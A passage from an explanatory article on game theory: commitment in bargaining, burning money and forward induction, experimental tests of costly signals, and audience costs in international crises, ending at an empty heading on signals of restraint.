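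*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) lets the two sides keep bargaining after a failed round. If both stick to their demands, they make new ones in the next round, though both prefer to settle earlier. When the sides are equally patient and always expect to settle without delay, the range is the same as in the one-round model. Greater patience helps a side in the same way as a higher penalty. If the union values a dollar in the next round at 95 cents today and the employer values it at 90 cents, the union's range rises from $72–$96 to about $90–$107.

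The sides can also delay agreement by opening with demands so extreme that neither wants to give in. The expectation of delay makes more divisions possible. If both value a dollar in the next round at 90 cents and think one round of delay is possible, Dutta's limits on the union's share widen to about $53 and $106. In some equilibria with delay, the sides gradually soften their extreme demands. If the penalties are not too small, the delay can last only so long.

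As the penalties grow very large while their ratio stays fixed, only one agreement is possible between sides that avoid needless delay. Dutta gives the example of two equally patient people with equal penalties dividing 100 chips. If one can exchange a chip for $3 and the other for $1, the first gets 25 chips and the second 75, so each receives $75. The Nash solution would give them 50 chips each, worth $150 and $50. In Dutta's model, the person with the more valuable chips has more to lose from a failed deal, while conceding a chip carries the same penalty for both.

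Dutta assumes that a side incurs a penalty for giving in during a round but can lower its demand in the next round without penalty. He argues that the public reacts mostly to the latest news and finds an open concession easier to recognise than a revised demand. When Canada negotiated with the United States in the 1980s over the waters of the Canadian Arctic archipelago, its public claim to sovereignty at first left it little room to compromise. In a later round, its negotiators sidestepped the question of sovereignty and in effect retreated from the claim without facing the same constraint. Other economists have assumed instead that a penalty attached to an opening demand lasts until the end of the negotiation.

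These models also assume that both sides know the penalties. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, each side learns its own penalty only after making its demand, and negotiations can fail. But commitment does not always make failure more likely. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which players could commit in advance to rejecting certain proposals. In late rounds, players lost almost none of the available gains, whether only responders could commit or proposers could too, while significant losses persisted in the game without commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen found this pattern consistent with reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity, neither of which appears in Muthoo's or Dutta's models.

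### Where penalties come from

Few negotiators use formal bets. Schelling describes union leaders who want a wage of $2 an hour and expect the employer to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that the employer can afford $2, and perhaps that negotiators who accept much less would be incompetent. If the leaders then settle for $1.60, they may lose their positions. The employer cannot easily remove this penalty, because it would have to change the minds of the whole membership rather than pay off one bettor.

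Governments can rouse public opinion so that backing down would hurt them politically. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, considers a territorial dispute between a minority government in a strong democracy, which could suffer badly for backing down, and an unelected government, which would suffer very little. He expects the elected government to get the better settlement. Tarar and Leventoǧlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, showed that such domestic penalties, known as audience costs, can provide leverage even when each side already knows the other's resolve.

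A legislature can bind its negotiators more tightly by fixing their position in law when it will not meet again in time to change it. In Schelling's example, Congress binds American officials this way, much as the board that could not meet for months bound its agent to $16,000.

Negotiators can also stake their reputation. A union that deals with many employers can argue that a concession to one would weaken its position with all the others. An employer with a single plant and a single union cannot make the same argument convincingly. If the two sides will meet again, either can say that giving in now would make the other expect more concessions later. Dutta adds the loss of face (social standing), which depends on how much someone concedes and who is watching.

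A reputation is at stake only if people can learn both the original demand and the final result. Secret talks remove the penalty, so a side with no public to answer to may insist on them. Schelling also thought that a negotiator could commit more firmly to a principle than to an arbitrary number. A union would struggle to explain why it must have $2.07½ an hour and could not accept $2.02¼, but the explanation is easier if the higher figure follows from a cost-of-living rule. Even then, the employer may be able to replace part of the wage with fringe benefits that are hard to value. The union's leaders could then accept less without visibly breaking their promise, and an employer who knows this has less reason to believe that they will hold out.

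## Burning money to show what one will do next

Burning money costs the same whatever the burner does next, unlike a penalty for backing down, so it did not deter the attacker in the bridge game. But it can help in a game with several equilibria, where each player's best choice depends on what the other is about to do. Someone who has just burned money presumably hopes to earn it back, and only some outcomes would allow that.

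Game theorists call this kind of inference forward induction. Unlike backward induction, it predicts a player's next move from what that player has already given up. Elon Kohlberg proposed the idea in 1981, using the example of a player who turns down a sure payoff in order to play a coordination game. Ben-Porath and Dekel applied it to burning money in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (1992). Eric van Damme had already given a similar example in *Stable Equilibria and Forward Induction* (1989), but Ben-Porath and Dekel learned of it only after drafting their paper.

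### An advantage that costs nothing

Two people want to spend an evening together. Row prefers a concert and Column prefers a play, and they must choose at the same time without talking. Economists call this game the battle of the sexes. With Ben-Porath and Dekel's numbers, and Row's payoff first, it looks like this:

| | Column goes to the concert | Column goes to the play |
|---|---|---|
| Row goes to the concert | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
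| Row goes to the play | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

Meeting at the concert and meeting at the play are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, both players randomise, so they often miss each other and each has an expected payoff of only 5/6. The payoffs in the table give no reason to expect Row's preferred equilibrium rather than Column's.

Now suppose that Row can publicly burn 2 before they choose. Column's payoffs stay the same, and Row's become:

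| Row's plan | If Column goes to the concert | If Column goes to the play |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the money, go to the concert | 5 | 0 |
| Keep the money, go to the play | 0 | 1 |
| Burn 2, go to the concert | 3 | −2 |
| Burn 2, go to the play | −2 | −1 |

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Row would never burn the money and then go to the play. That gives her −1 at best, and she could get at least 0 by going to the play with her money intact.
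2. If Column sees Row burn the money, he should therefore expect her at the concert. He will go there too, because 1 is better than 0.
3. Row can work this out, so she knows that she can get 3 by burning the money and going to the concert.
4. If Row keeps her money, she cannot be planning to go to the play. That would give her at most 1, and she has just passed up 3.
5. Column can work this out as well, so he goes to the concert even when Row has burned nothing.
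6. Row therefore keeps her money, goes to the concert and gets 5.

Row gets her favourite outcome without burning any money, so Ben-Porath and Dekel admit that "signalling" is a loose word for this. Column infers what she will do next from the fact that she could have burned money but didn't.

The amount Row can burn matters. Without burning anything, she can guarantee herself 5/6 on average by going to the concert one time in six and to the play otherwise. If she could burn only 0.1, she might burn it, meet Column at the play and end with 0.9, which is more than 5/6, so Column could not infer from the burning where she was going. If she could burn only 4.5, she would have at most 0.5 left after the concert, so she would have a good reason to keep her money even if she expected to end up at the play. Any single amount between 1/6 and 4 avoids both problems.

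### Why small amounts can be necessary

In other games no single amount works, even when both players want the same thing. Suppose meeting at the concert is worth 90 to each player, meeting at the play is worth 72 to each, and missing each other is worth nothing. Row can guarantee herself an average of 40 by choosing the concert with probability 4/9. She has to burn at least 32 to show that she is not going to the play, since a smaller loss would leave her with more than 40 if they met there. But after burning 32 she can get no more than 58 at the concert. Column knows that she could hope for 72 at the play if she burned nothing, so he learns nothing when she keeps her money.

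Row can solve this problem if she can choose among several amounts. Suppose she can burn any multiple of 10. Burning 50 or more is never worthwhile, because it leaves her with at most the 40 that she can guarantee anyway. The argument starts with 40 and works down:

| Amount burned | Most Row could get at the play | What Row can already secure | What she gets at the concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 40 | 50 |
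| 30 | 42 | 50 | 60 |
| 20 | 52 | 60 | 70 |
| 10 | 62 | 70 | 80 |
| 0 | 72 | 80 | 90 |

In each row of the table, going to the play would give Row less than she can already secure, so Column should expect her at the concert. That secures her a higher payoff, which makes burning the next smaller amount convincing. By the last row, Column expects her at the concert even though she has burned nothing.

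Ben-Porath and Dekel proved that the same procedure works in any two-player game with finitely many options if three conditions hold. The player who can burn must prefer one outcome to all others. The other player's choice in that outcome must be strictly his best reply. She must also be able to burn in units smaller than the gap between her best and next-best payoffs, which is 18 in the example. Only her favourite outcome then survives, and she burns nothing.

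The proof can fail when players have infinitely many options. Suppose two players each name a number between 0 and 1, and both receive that number if they match and nothing if they don't. Row's best outcome is 1, but other outcomes come arbitrarily close to it, so no unit of burned money is small enough for the proof to work. Burning 0.3 shows only that Row will name a number above 0.3.

Any visible, wasteful act can serve the same purpose as burning money. In another of Ben-Porath and Dekel's examples, a worker is worth either 1 or 2 to a firm and knows which. The worker first buys any amount of education, which adds nothing to their output. Each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. The worker and the firm then name wages at the same time, in steps of 0.1. If the firm offers at least what the worker asks, the worker is hired at the wage they asked for.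 Otherwise, the worker is not hired.

Only one outcome passes the test. The less productive worker buys no education and earns 0.9, while the more productive one buys one unit and earns 1.9. The more productive worker has to spend 0.5 to prove their ability, because the less productive worker would gain by copying any smaller purchase. Neither worker spends anything to support their wage demand, although the wage gives them nearly all the gain from the job. The firm agrees to it because either worker could have bought a little more education to show that they would insist on a higher wage.

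### When the other player can burn too

The argument's weakness is that only one player can burn money. Suppose Column can also burn 2, after seeing what Row has done. Whatever Row has burned is gone, so Column faces the original game as the only player who can still burn. The same six steps, with the roles reversed, lead to the outcome in which Column gets 5 and Row gets 1, so Row has no reason to burn anything. If players take turns, the one with the last chance to burn has the advantage. Players who want different outcomes will therefore compete for the last turn, and the model does not explain who gets it.

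A reply of this kind also defeats other forms of forward induction. Suppose Row can either take a sure 2 or give it up and play the concert game. Going to the play would give her at most 1, so giving up the 2 shows that she is going to the concert, and she gets 5. But if Column can burn 2 after she gives up her sure payoff, he can secure 3 at the play. He will then insist on the play without burning anything. Row would end with 1, so she takes the sure 2, which is 3 less than she would get if Column could not burn.

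Players who agree on the best outcome may still fail to reach it if they burn money at the same time. Ben-Porath and Dekel consider a game in which each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 6 if neither does, while a player who cooperates alone gets 0 and leaves the other with 7. Before choosing, each can burn 1.5. The step-by-step elimination now removes almost nothing. Both players might burn and then refuse to cooperate, which leaves each with 4.5. This can happen if each expected cooperation only if they were the only one to burn. The argument works again if the players burn in sequence, each seeing only what earlier players did, and then all choose at once.

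Counter-signals can undermine only signals about plans. The firm would gain nothing by answering a worker's education with an expensive gesture of its own, because the worker's ability would not change. Nor would a counter-signal change the hidden willingness to fight that a state reveals by burning money. But Row's plan for the evening depends on what she expects Column to do, and Column can change that expectation. Ben-Porath and Dekel concluded that, outside simple models, signalling a future action is "at the least, problematic".

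### How much reasoning the argument needs

Column has to draw a conclusion from something that Row did not do, and he can do so only if he trusts a long chain of reasoning. One can measure the chain by repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. In the concert game this takes five rounds:

| Round | Plan removed |
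|---|---|
| 1 | Row burns the money and goes to the play |
| 2 | Column goes to the play after seeing the money burn |
| 3 | Row keeps the money and goes to the play |
| 4 | Column goes to the play after seeing Row keep the money |
| 5 | Row burns the money and goes to the concert |

Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) worked out what players must assume about one another for such a procedure to describe their behaviour. According to the summary in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016), each round after the first requires one more layer of assumptions about the other player's rationality. The concert game takes five rounds, so it requires rational players and four such layers. The game worth 90 or 72, with units of 10, takes eleven rounds and so requires ten layers.

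Column can work out why Row burned money after two rounds of reasoning, but he needs four to work out why she kept it. We should therefore expect burning to influence people more often than having the option and not using it, although the theory's most striking prediction concerns the unused option.

Column must also keep believing that Row is rational after she does something strange. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) made this precise with strong belief, under which players keep believing that someone is rational as long as some rational plan could explain what that person has done. If Column thinks that people who burn money are confused, the argument stops at the second step. Ben-Porath and Dekel acknowledge a simpler objection from Ariel Rubinstein, that people may not see burning money as relevant to the game.

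### Experiments with conflicting interests

Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested the argument in 2005 with a battle-of-the-sexes game. Blume and colleagues report that the results supported the theory when players saw the game as a sequence of moves, but not when they saw it as one table of complete strategies, although the two forms are equivalent in theory. In the sequential form, players who could burn money gained substantially, and they burned it only about 6 per cent of the time. Such a low rate fits the theory, but players who saw no point in burning money would also rarely burn it.

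Huck and Müller found another reason for doubt in a control condition where the first player chose between two identical games, a choice that reveals nothing about that player's plans. First players still tended to get their preferred outcome, much as they did when they could burn money. Moving first seems to have been enough to make their preferred outcome the obvious one to coordinate on. Other evidence on this effect is mixed. In an experiment modelled on market entry, the established firm usually kept the market to itself even without first investing in capacity, but timing had only weak effects in an experiment on strategic moves in bargaining.

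Beck and colleagues (2013), in *Shaping beliefs in experimental markets for expert services*, gave players the option to burn money in a market where experts sell services to customers. The option did not raise players' payoffs, whether or not they used it. Beck and colleagues were puzzled that burning money had no effect, but not surprised that an unused option had none, because such an effect would require many layers of reasoning.

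A later experiment in Wrocław, Poland, tried to make the reasoning easier and to separate it from the advantage of moving first. Its 96 participants, all of them students, chose between two sets of coloured shapes on a screen. Two players who chose different sets each received every shape in their own set. If they chose the same set, one player received its circles and the other its squares. The payoffs, with the circle player's first, were:

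| | Square player takes the large set | Square player takes the small set |
|---|---|---|
| Circle player takes the large set | 4, 3 | 7, 5 |
| Circle player takes the small set | 5, 7 | 4, 1 |

Participants first practised this game, then a version in which one to three black circles were worthless to the circle player. In the main part of the experiment, the circle player chose between two versions that differed by one black circle, so choosing the worse version meant burning one unit. With one black circle, the circle player was sure of at least 3. With two, the circle player could get more than 3 only by being the only one to take the large set, which was then worth 5. Someone who chose two black circles should therefore be planning to take the large set.

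In the control sessions, the circle player pressed one of two keys without knowing which version each key selected. The order of moves was the same, but any loss was accidental, so it could not reveal a plan.

Circle players deliberately burned a unit in 37.5 per cent of the main trials. They got their preferred outcome in 38 per cent of the trials in which they burned a unit, compared with 12 per cent of those in which they did not. Burning made circle players more likely to choose the large set and square players less likely to choose it. Both effects were much weaker when the loss was accidental, so moving first cannot explain them.

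Burning seems to have changed behaviour, but it did not clearly make the burner better off. Suppose the circle player chooses between one and two black circles, and the overall frequencies apply. A player who burned nothing would earn about 3.85 on average, because half of those trials ended with the circle player alone on the small set, which still paid 4. A player who burned would get 5 in 38 per cent of trials and at most 3 in the rest, or no more than 3.76 on average. This comparison is rough because the players chose for themselves when to burn.

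The results only weakly supported the idea that the option to burn money helps a player who doesn't use it. When circle players burned nothing, they got their preferred outcome in 12 per cent of trials in the main sessions and 8 per cent in the control sessions. Yet their less favourable equilibrium, with the square player alone on the large set, occurred in 50 per cent of the main trials without burning, compared with 41 per cent of the practice rounds, where nobody could burn. Square players may have taken the choice not to burn as a sign that the circle player would yield, which is the opposite of the theory's fifth step. Experience could also explain the difference, since the practice rounds always came first.

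The experimenters tracked the eyes of one participant in each of the 16 sessions. When the circle player chose deliberately, square players looked at the rejected version in 62.5 per cent of trials, compared with 14 per cent in the control sessions. Looking at the rejected version was the only sure way to find out whether the circle player had burned anything. In the main trials where the square player looked, the circle player got their preferred outcome 69 per cent of the time after burning and 4 per cent of the time when they had not burned anything. These figures come from few people, but they suggest that burning works mainly on opponents who check what the burner gave up.

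### Experiments with shared interests

The clearest evidence that an unused option can matter comes from a game in which the players want the same outcome. Blume and colleagues had 250 people in Pittsburgh play a game with a safe choice, which always paid 800 points, and a risky choice, which paid 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise. Before choosing, each player could send a message naming one of the choices, and in some conditions the sender had to pay for it. Paying for a message is a way of burning money that also makes an explicit suggestion.

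Since both players could pay at the same time, eliminating dominated strategies gives almost no prediction, as in Ben-Porath and Dekel's game worth 9 or 6. Even after seeing Bob send a costly message, Ann might not know what he will do, because he may have paid in the hope that she would send one too. Blume and colleagues therefore used a stronger version of forward induction, which Govindan and Wilson published in 2009. In this version, players start from an equilibrium they both expect and interpret any unexpected move in light of it.

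Suppose Ann and Bob both expect to send nothing and play safe, for 800 each. If Bob unexpectedly pays 100 for a message, he can end with more than 800 only by making the risky choice, which would leave him with 900. Ann should conclude that he will make it and do the same. The safe equilibrium is therefore unstable. The only equilibrium without randomising that survives this test is the one in which both players send nothing and make the risky choice. If a message costs 300, however, the sender can end with at most 700. Sending it would not be rational under any plan, so the option to send it should have no effect.

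Each person played 40 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each. The results closely followed the prediction:

| Cost of a message | Players who suggested the risky choice | Risky choices overall | Risky choices when neither player sent a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages possible | – | 42% | 42% |
| Free | 89% | 87% | Too few cases |
| 10 | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% | 72% |
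| 300 | 5% | 28% | 23% |

Even a cost of 10 points, less than half a cent, stopped most people from sending messages. Most of them still made the risky choice if a message would have been worth buying. Learning cannot fully explain this pattern, because it already appeared in the first round. About 80 per cent of players made the risky choice when a message cost 10 or 100 points, compared with 56 per cent when it cost 300 and 53 per cent when players could not send messages.

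The evidence is weakest for the condition without messages, which had only three sessions. In one of them, players made the risky choice 85 per cent of the time. The comparison with messages that cost 300 is firmer, because players made the risky choice less than 30 per cent of the time in each of those five sessions. Blume and colleagues also found that neither of two standard models of imperfect reasoning could explain the results.

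The risky outcome was best for both of these players, so neither had to overcome any opposition. The result shows that a forgone cost can help people trust each other, but gives little reason to think it can make an unwilling opponent yield. The explicit suggestion probably mattered too. In an earlier coordination experiment by Manzini, Sadrieh and Vriend, players could send each other "smiles", which did not refer to any choice in the game. When smiles cost money, players sent them in less than 1 per cent of cases.

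### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because some experiments made the inference harder than others. The Wrocław participants had practice, pictures and an obvious guaranteed payoff to compare with the burner's choice. The circle player also started from a weak position, with more to gain from trying something unusual. Huck and Müller's players had to work out the same logic from numerical payoffs, and their results changed with how the game was presented.

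Experiments with outside options, where a player gives up a sure payoff to enter a game, require fewer steps of reasoning than those with an unused option to burn money, but their results are also mixed. *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (1993) found only limited support for forward induction. The outside option changed how people played, but partly because offering it to only one player drew attention to that player's preferred outcome. In *An experiment on forward vs. backward induction*, a rival theory of how players select an equilibrium fitted the data much better than forward induction did. Existing models of fairness also predicted that forward induction would play no role in that experiment. Brandts and Holt (1995) found that people followed forward induction only in simple games, where removing dominated strategies is enough.

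People can understand the argument and still not act on it. Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), in *Forward induction*, asked participants in an outside-option game for detailed reports of their thinking. Many reports showed an excellent grasp of the argument, and the participants who wrote them were more likely to behave as it predicts. However, first movers who understood the signal were often not confident that the other player would understand it too.

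A simpler habit could produce some of the same behaviour. Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer suggested in 1996 that people who have paid to play a game avoid choices certain to lose them money, and expect others to do the same. If Row burns 2 in the concert game and then goes to the play, she loses money whatever Column does. Column could therefore predict that she will go to the concert without considering what she might have earned by keeping her money. This habit would make burning effective, but it gives Column no reason to yield when Row has burned nothing. It also doesn't explain the Wrocław results, since nobody there could end with a negative payoff.

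Blume and colleagues suspected that their result would not hold in groups larger than two. When they let groups of nine send costly messages in a related game, people again sent few of them, which hurt coordination more than it had in pairs.

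## Costly signals of resolve in a crisis

In the concert game, Column wanted to know where Row would go that evening, and her plan depended on what she expected him to do. Rivals in a crisis usually want to know whether the other side cares enough about the dispute to fight, which is more settled than a plan. Each side knows how much it cares and has reason to exaggerate. Game theorists call such a hidden characteristic a player's type. Burning money can reveal a type with much less reasoning than it takes to reveal a plan, because the opponent only has to work out which types would find the expense worthwhile.

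### The price of being believed

Suppose some defenders of the island are resolved and others are not, and an attacker cannot tell them apart. A resolved defender values the island at 10 and would fight for it. Fighting is worth 3 on average, so this defender gains 7 if the attacker stays home. An unresolved defender values the island at 4 and would retreat, because retreating is worth 0 and fighting is worth −2. It therefore gains 4 if the attacker stays home.

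Either kind of defender can say that it will fight, so an attacker should ignore the claim. Publicly burning 3 is no more convincing, since an unresolved defender would also burn 3 to gain 4. But an unresolved defender would lose 1 by burning 5, while a resolved one, which stands to gain 7, would still have a net gain of 2. Any amount between 4 and 7 separates the two kinds. The smallest such amount is 4, if we assume that an unresolved defender doesn't bluff when it would gain nothing. Burning 4 leaves the resolved defender with a net gain of 3.

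The amount a resolved defender must burn to be believed therefore depends on what a successful bluff would be worth to an unresolved one. If deterrence were worth 4 to both, the resolved defender would have to burn its entire gain. *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication* (Liu and Yu, 2026) shows more generally that if all types value the other side's possible responses equally, voluntarily burning money can never leave the sender better off than free messages would.

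The signal also fails if the resolved side has too little to gain from deterrence. A defender so strong that fighting was worth 8 to it would gain only 2 from deterring an attack, so it would not burn 4 to do so, even though it is the kind of defender an attacker should fear.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) compared burning money, which he called "sinking costs", with attaching a penalty to retreat, which he called "tying hands". The penalty in the second case is domestic audience costs. His example of a sunk cost is mobilising troops, but Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that mobilising also puts a country in a better position to win.

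A comparison of the two methods must include attackers that will come even if they are certain to meet resistance. Suppose the defender wins a fight five times in six, fighting costs an attacker 1, and the island's value to different attackers ranges evenly from 0 to 12. (The defender's payoffs above fit these odds if fighting costs the defender 5⅓.) An attacker that is sure of a fight then expects to gain only if it values the island at more than 6. Half of all attackers do, so even certain resistance will not deter them.

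A reputation for resolve now deters only half of the attackers, so it is worth 2 to an unresolved defender, and a resolved defender has to burn 2 to prove itself. The resolved defender gets 10 half the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 4.5 after subtracting the 2 it burned. The unresolved defender burns nothing, is always attacked, and gets 0.

Suppose the defender can instead make a public pledge and would lose slightly more than 2 by breaking it. An unresolved defender who has pledged prefers fighting, at −2, to retreating. Attackers therefore have equal reason to fear both types of defender, and half of them don't attack. The unresolved defender gets 4 half the time and −2 the other half, an average of 1, so it is willing to make the pledge. A resolved defender who pledges gets 6.5. Both do better than with burnt money, and neither ever incurs the penalty for breaking the pledge.

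The pledge also makes war more likely. Suppose half of all defenders are resolved and half of all attackers are determined. When defenders signal by burning money, war occurs only if a determined attacker meets a resolved defender, so the chance of war is 25 per cent. When every defender has made the pledge, every determined attacker meets resistance, and the chance rises to 50 per cent. The chance of an attack falls from 75 to 50 per cent, but every attack now leads to war because no defender retreats.

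Fearon's model also implies that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but that being able to do so raises the risk of war. He suggested that this advantage might explain why many crises look like competitions in creating audience costs. Leaders in his model never bluff with either kind of signal, which he admitted was a puzzle because actual leaders sometimes do.

Tying hands does not always force unresolved defenders to fight. If three quarters of attackers were beyond deterrence, an unresolved defender who had to fight would get −0.5 on average, so it would not want to bind itself. A resolved defender could then prove its resolve with a pledge carrying a penalty of 4/3. An unresolved defender who copied the pledge and planned to retreat would gain 4 a quarter of the time and lose 4/3 the rest, averaging zero. War would be no more likely than with burnt money, and the resolved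 defender would lose nothing by signaling. But a bluffer incurs the penalty only when an attack comes, so, as Sawada and colleagues point out, the penalty has to be larger than the sum a state would otherwise have to burn, which here is 1.

### Choosing the signal before knowing one's resolve

The money that a resolved state burns in these models is a pure loss, and Sawada and colleagues propose a way to avoid most of it. Ordinarily, a state decides how much to burn after it learns how much it cares about a dispute. In their proposal, the state commits beforehand to a rule that sets how much it will burn depending on how much it turns out to care. The attacker sees both the rule and the burning, and the state remains free to fight or retreat.

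The rule makes bluffing impossible, because an unresolved state can't choose to burn what the rule assigns to a resolved one. The expense no longer has to be large enough to discourage imitation, only large enough to be seen. If 0.1 is the smallest expense that attackers would notice, the resolved defender burns 0.1 instead of 2, and its payoff rises from 4.5 to 6.4. The chance of war stays at 25 per cent, because attackers learn the same thing as before.

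Because the rule alone determines what the expense signals, the defender can also choose a rule that reverses the signal. Suppose that 80 per cent of defenders are resolved. A rule under which resolved defenders burn 0.1 costs 0.08 on average, while a rule under which unresolved defenders burn it costs only 0.02. The second rule is better, so a defender signals resolve by doing nothing, and an unresolved defender pays to reveal that it will retreat. A defender that already knew it was unresolved would not choose this rule, but the rule is attractive beforehand, because the defender will probably turn out to be resolved. Its average payoff under this rule is 5.18, compared with 3.6 if it burns money without a rule.

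Sending no signal would cost even less, but attackers who couldn't tell the two kinds apart would attack 80 per cent of the time, and the defender's average payoff would be only 3.68. Sawada and colleagues show that full separation is best if each increase in the attacker's confidence helps the defender more than the last. This condition holds for several common distributions of attackers' valuations, provided the average attacker values the prize highly enough relative to its costs of war.

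The rule is hard to make binding. A defender who learns that it is unresolved could gain 2 by breaking the rule and passing for resolved, so attackers must trust that someone will assess its resolve honestly and carry out the rule. Sawada and colleagues suggest legislation or automated systems, and cite the American military's alert levels as a precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that any reduction in readiness would be a sign to the Soviet Union. He also wanted the bomber force to stand down soon, because the alert was using up large quantities of spare parts. But alert levels mainly reflect how serious a threat is, which outsiders can partly judge for themselves, while a state's resolve is much harder for them to check.

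A state that could fully commit to how it reveals information would hardly need to burn money. Liu and Yu note that burning money is redundant for such senders, and find that it is most useful to senders with partial powers of commitment. In their model, a sender commits to a mediator, such as a self-executing contract, that sends messages and burns the sender's money based on what the sender reports. The sender can still lie to the mediator, but the mediator can attach heavy losses to certain messages. These losses reduce the temptation to lie enough that more persuasive messages remain believable without any burning.

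### When audience costs are small

Even with the best rule, burning money is worse for the defender than a pledge with a large enough penalty. But many states may be unable to create such a penalty. Suppose the largest penalty available is 0.5, which is too small to make an unresolved defender fight or to stop it from bluffing.

If half of all defenders are resolved, the unresolved ones now make the pledge about 58 per cent of the time. An attacker who sees a pledge thinks there is a 63 per cent chance that the defender means it, and only one attacker in nine is deterred. A bluffer therefore gains 4 one time in nine and loses 0.5 the other eight times, so on average it does no better or worse than if it admitted weakness. The table compares the results of each method in this example.

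| Defender's method | Resolved defender's payoff | Unresolved defender's payoff | Average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 3.5 | 0.29 | 1.89 | 46% |
| Burning money | 4.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 25% |
| Burning money under a rule | 6.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Pledge, penalty just above 2 | 6.5 | 1 | 3.75 | 50% |
| Pledge, penalty at most 0.5 | 3.78 | 0 | 1.89 | 44% |

The small penalty gives the defender almost exactly the same average payoff as sending no signal. It also leads to more wars than burnt money does, because it leaves attackers unsure whether the defender is resolved, and some attack a resolved defender they would have avoided had they known. Large penalties also cause extra wars, but by making unresolved defenders fight.

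Whether burning money is better than a pledge with a small penalty depends on how many defenders are resolved. As resolved defenders become more common, more defenders have to burn money and fewer have to pay for a failed bluff. In this example, the two methods give the same average payoff when 80 per cent of defenders are resolved, and the pledge is better above that. Burning money under a rule is better than the pledge whatever the percentage of resolved defenders.

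Being able to create a larger penalty can hurt a defender. If 90 per cent of defenders are resolved, all defenders, including the unresolved ones, make the strongest pledge available, because a weaker one would make them look unresolved. Attackers therefore learn nothing from the pledges, but unresolved defenders still incur the penalty whenever they retreat. Cutting the largest possible penalty from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the average payoff from 4.68 to 4.70.

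### Do publics punish empty threats?

The case for tying hands thus depends on whether audience costs exist and how large they are. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence, using experiments embedded in opinion surveys. Under a wide range of conditions, respondents disapproved of a leader who escalated a crisis and then backed down, and they disapproved more strongly when the leader had escalated further.

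Public disapproval of backing down commits a leader to fight only if fighting would be less politically damaging. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, criticised Tomz's study because it did not compare audience costs with the costs of going to war. They ran two large survey experiments that measured a president's approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

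Records of past disputes are hard to interpret because the largest audience costs may never appear in them. If a leader is known to suffer heavily for backing down, opponents may give way early and the leader may avoid bluffing. Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, tried to solve this problem with a statistical model that estimates audience costs whether or not leaders incurred them. They found larger costs for democratic leaders, in some cases large enough to make war preferable to concession. This is the strongest evidence here that audience costs can bind leaders, but it depends on the model accurately describing how leaders choose.

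Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, concluded that larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful, because they discourage opponents from starting disputes. This result and Fearon's can both hold, because he compared tying hands with sinking costs, not with weaker audience costs. For example, if 90 per cent of the island's attackers were deterrable, a binding pledge would lead to war 10 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for burnt money and about 44 per cent for no signal.

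Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They separated the harm a leader suffers for breaking their word from the harm of losing the dispute, which the leader would suffer even without having made a threat. Publics seemed to care mostly about the policy and national honour. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs played a secondary part in a few crises, but only where the public had favoured a hard line from the start.

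They also found that leaders rarely want to tie their hands. Leaders usually warn of unspecified consequences, which lets them back down later, for example by saying that a minor measure such as a sporting boycott has fulfilled the threat. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, likewise argues that states avoid tying their hands because they fear ending up in the wrong war. Vague threats may even be popular. In survey experiments in China, Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, found that people disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat, but approved of vague threats that came to nothing.

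An audience cost also has to be visible to the other side. Historians have found little sign that Khrushchev paid attention to Kennedy's domestic position during the Cuban missile crisis, although Kennedy had announced the blockade on television. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this with a survey of 1,404 Americans in October 2025. Participants read about a country that wanted the United States to leave a military base in a neighbouring state. In one version the country threatened to remove the base by force, and in the other it made no threat. In both, it ended up taking no action.

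Participants who read about the empty threat were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think the country's people would approve of their leader. The drop was 27.1 points when the country was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who had read about a threat were also more likely, before they learned how the crisis ended, to expect an attack if the United States stayed. The increase was 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship.

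This is good evidence that ordinary people understand how an empty threat can hurt a foreign leader. It is weaker evidence that the threat worked because of audience costs, since people might believe a threat for other reasons, such as the country's reputation abroad. The participants were also members of the public answering direct questions about approval that a government under pressure may never consider. Burnt money may not even work as a signal. Takei and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Kai Quek in which resolved players were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents did not find their threats any more credible.

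Sawada and colleagues accept that audience costs exist but say there is weaker evidence that they are usually large enough to commit a state. They cite a review by Hoshiro (2025), *Thirty Years of the Audience Cost Theory*, and a 2026 meta-analysis of case studies by Shiping Tang. The surveys and the histories can be reconciled. A public may well punish a leader who fails to carry out an explicit threat, but leaders who know this make vague threats instead. The table's row with the small penalty is therefore probably a better guide to most actual threats than the row with the large one.

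### Signals of restraint

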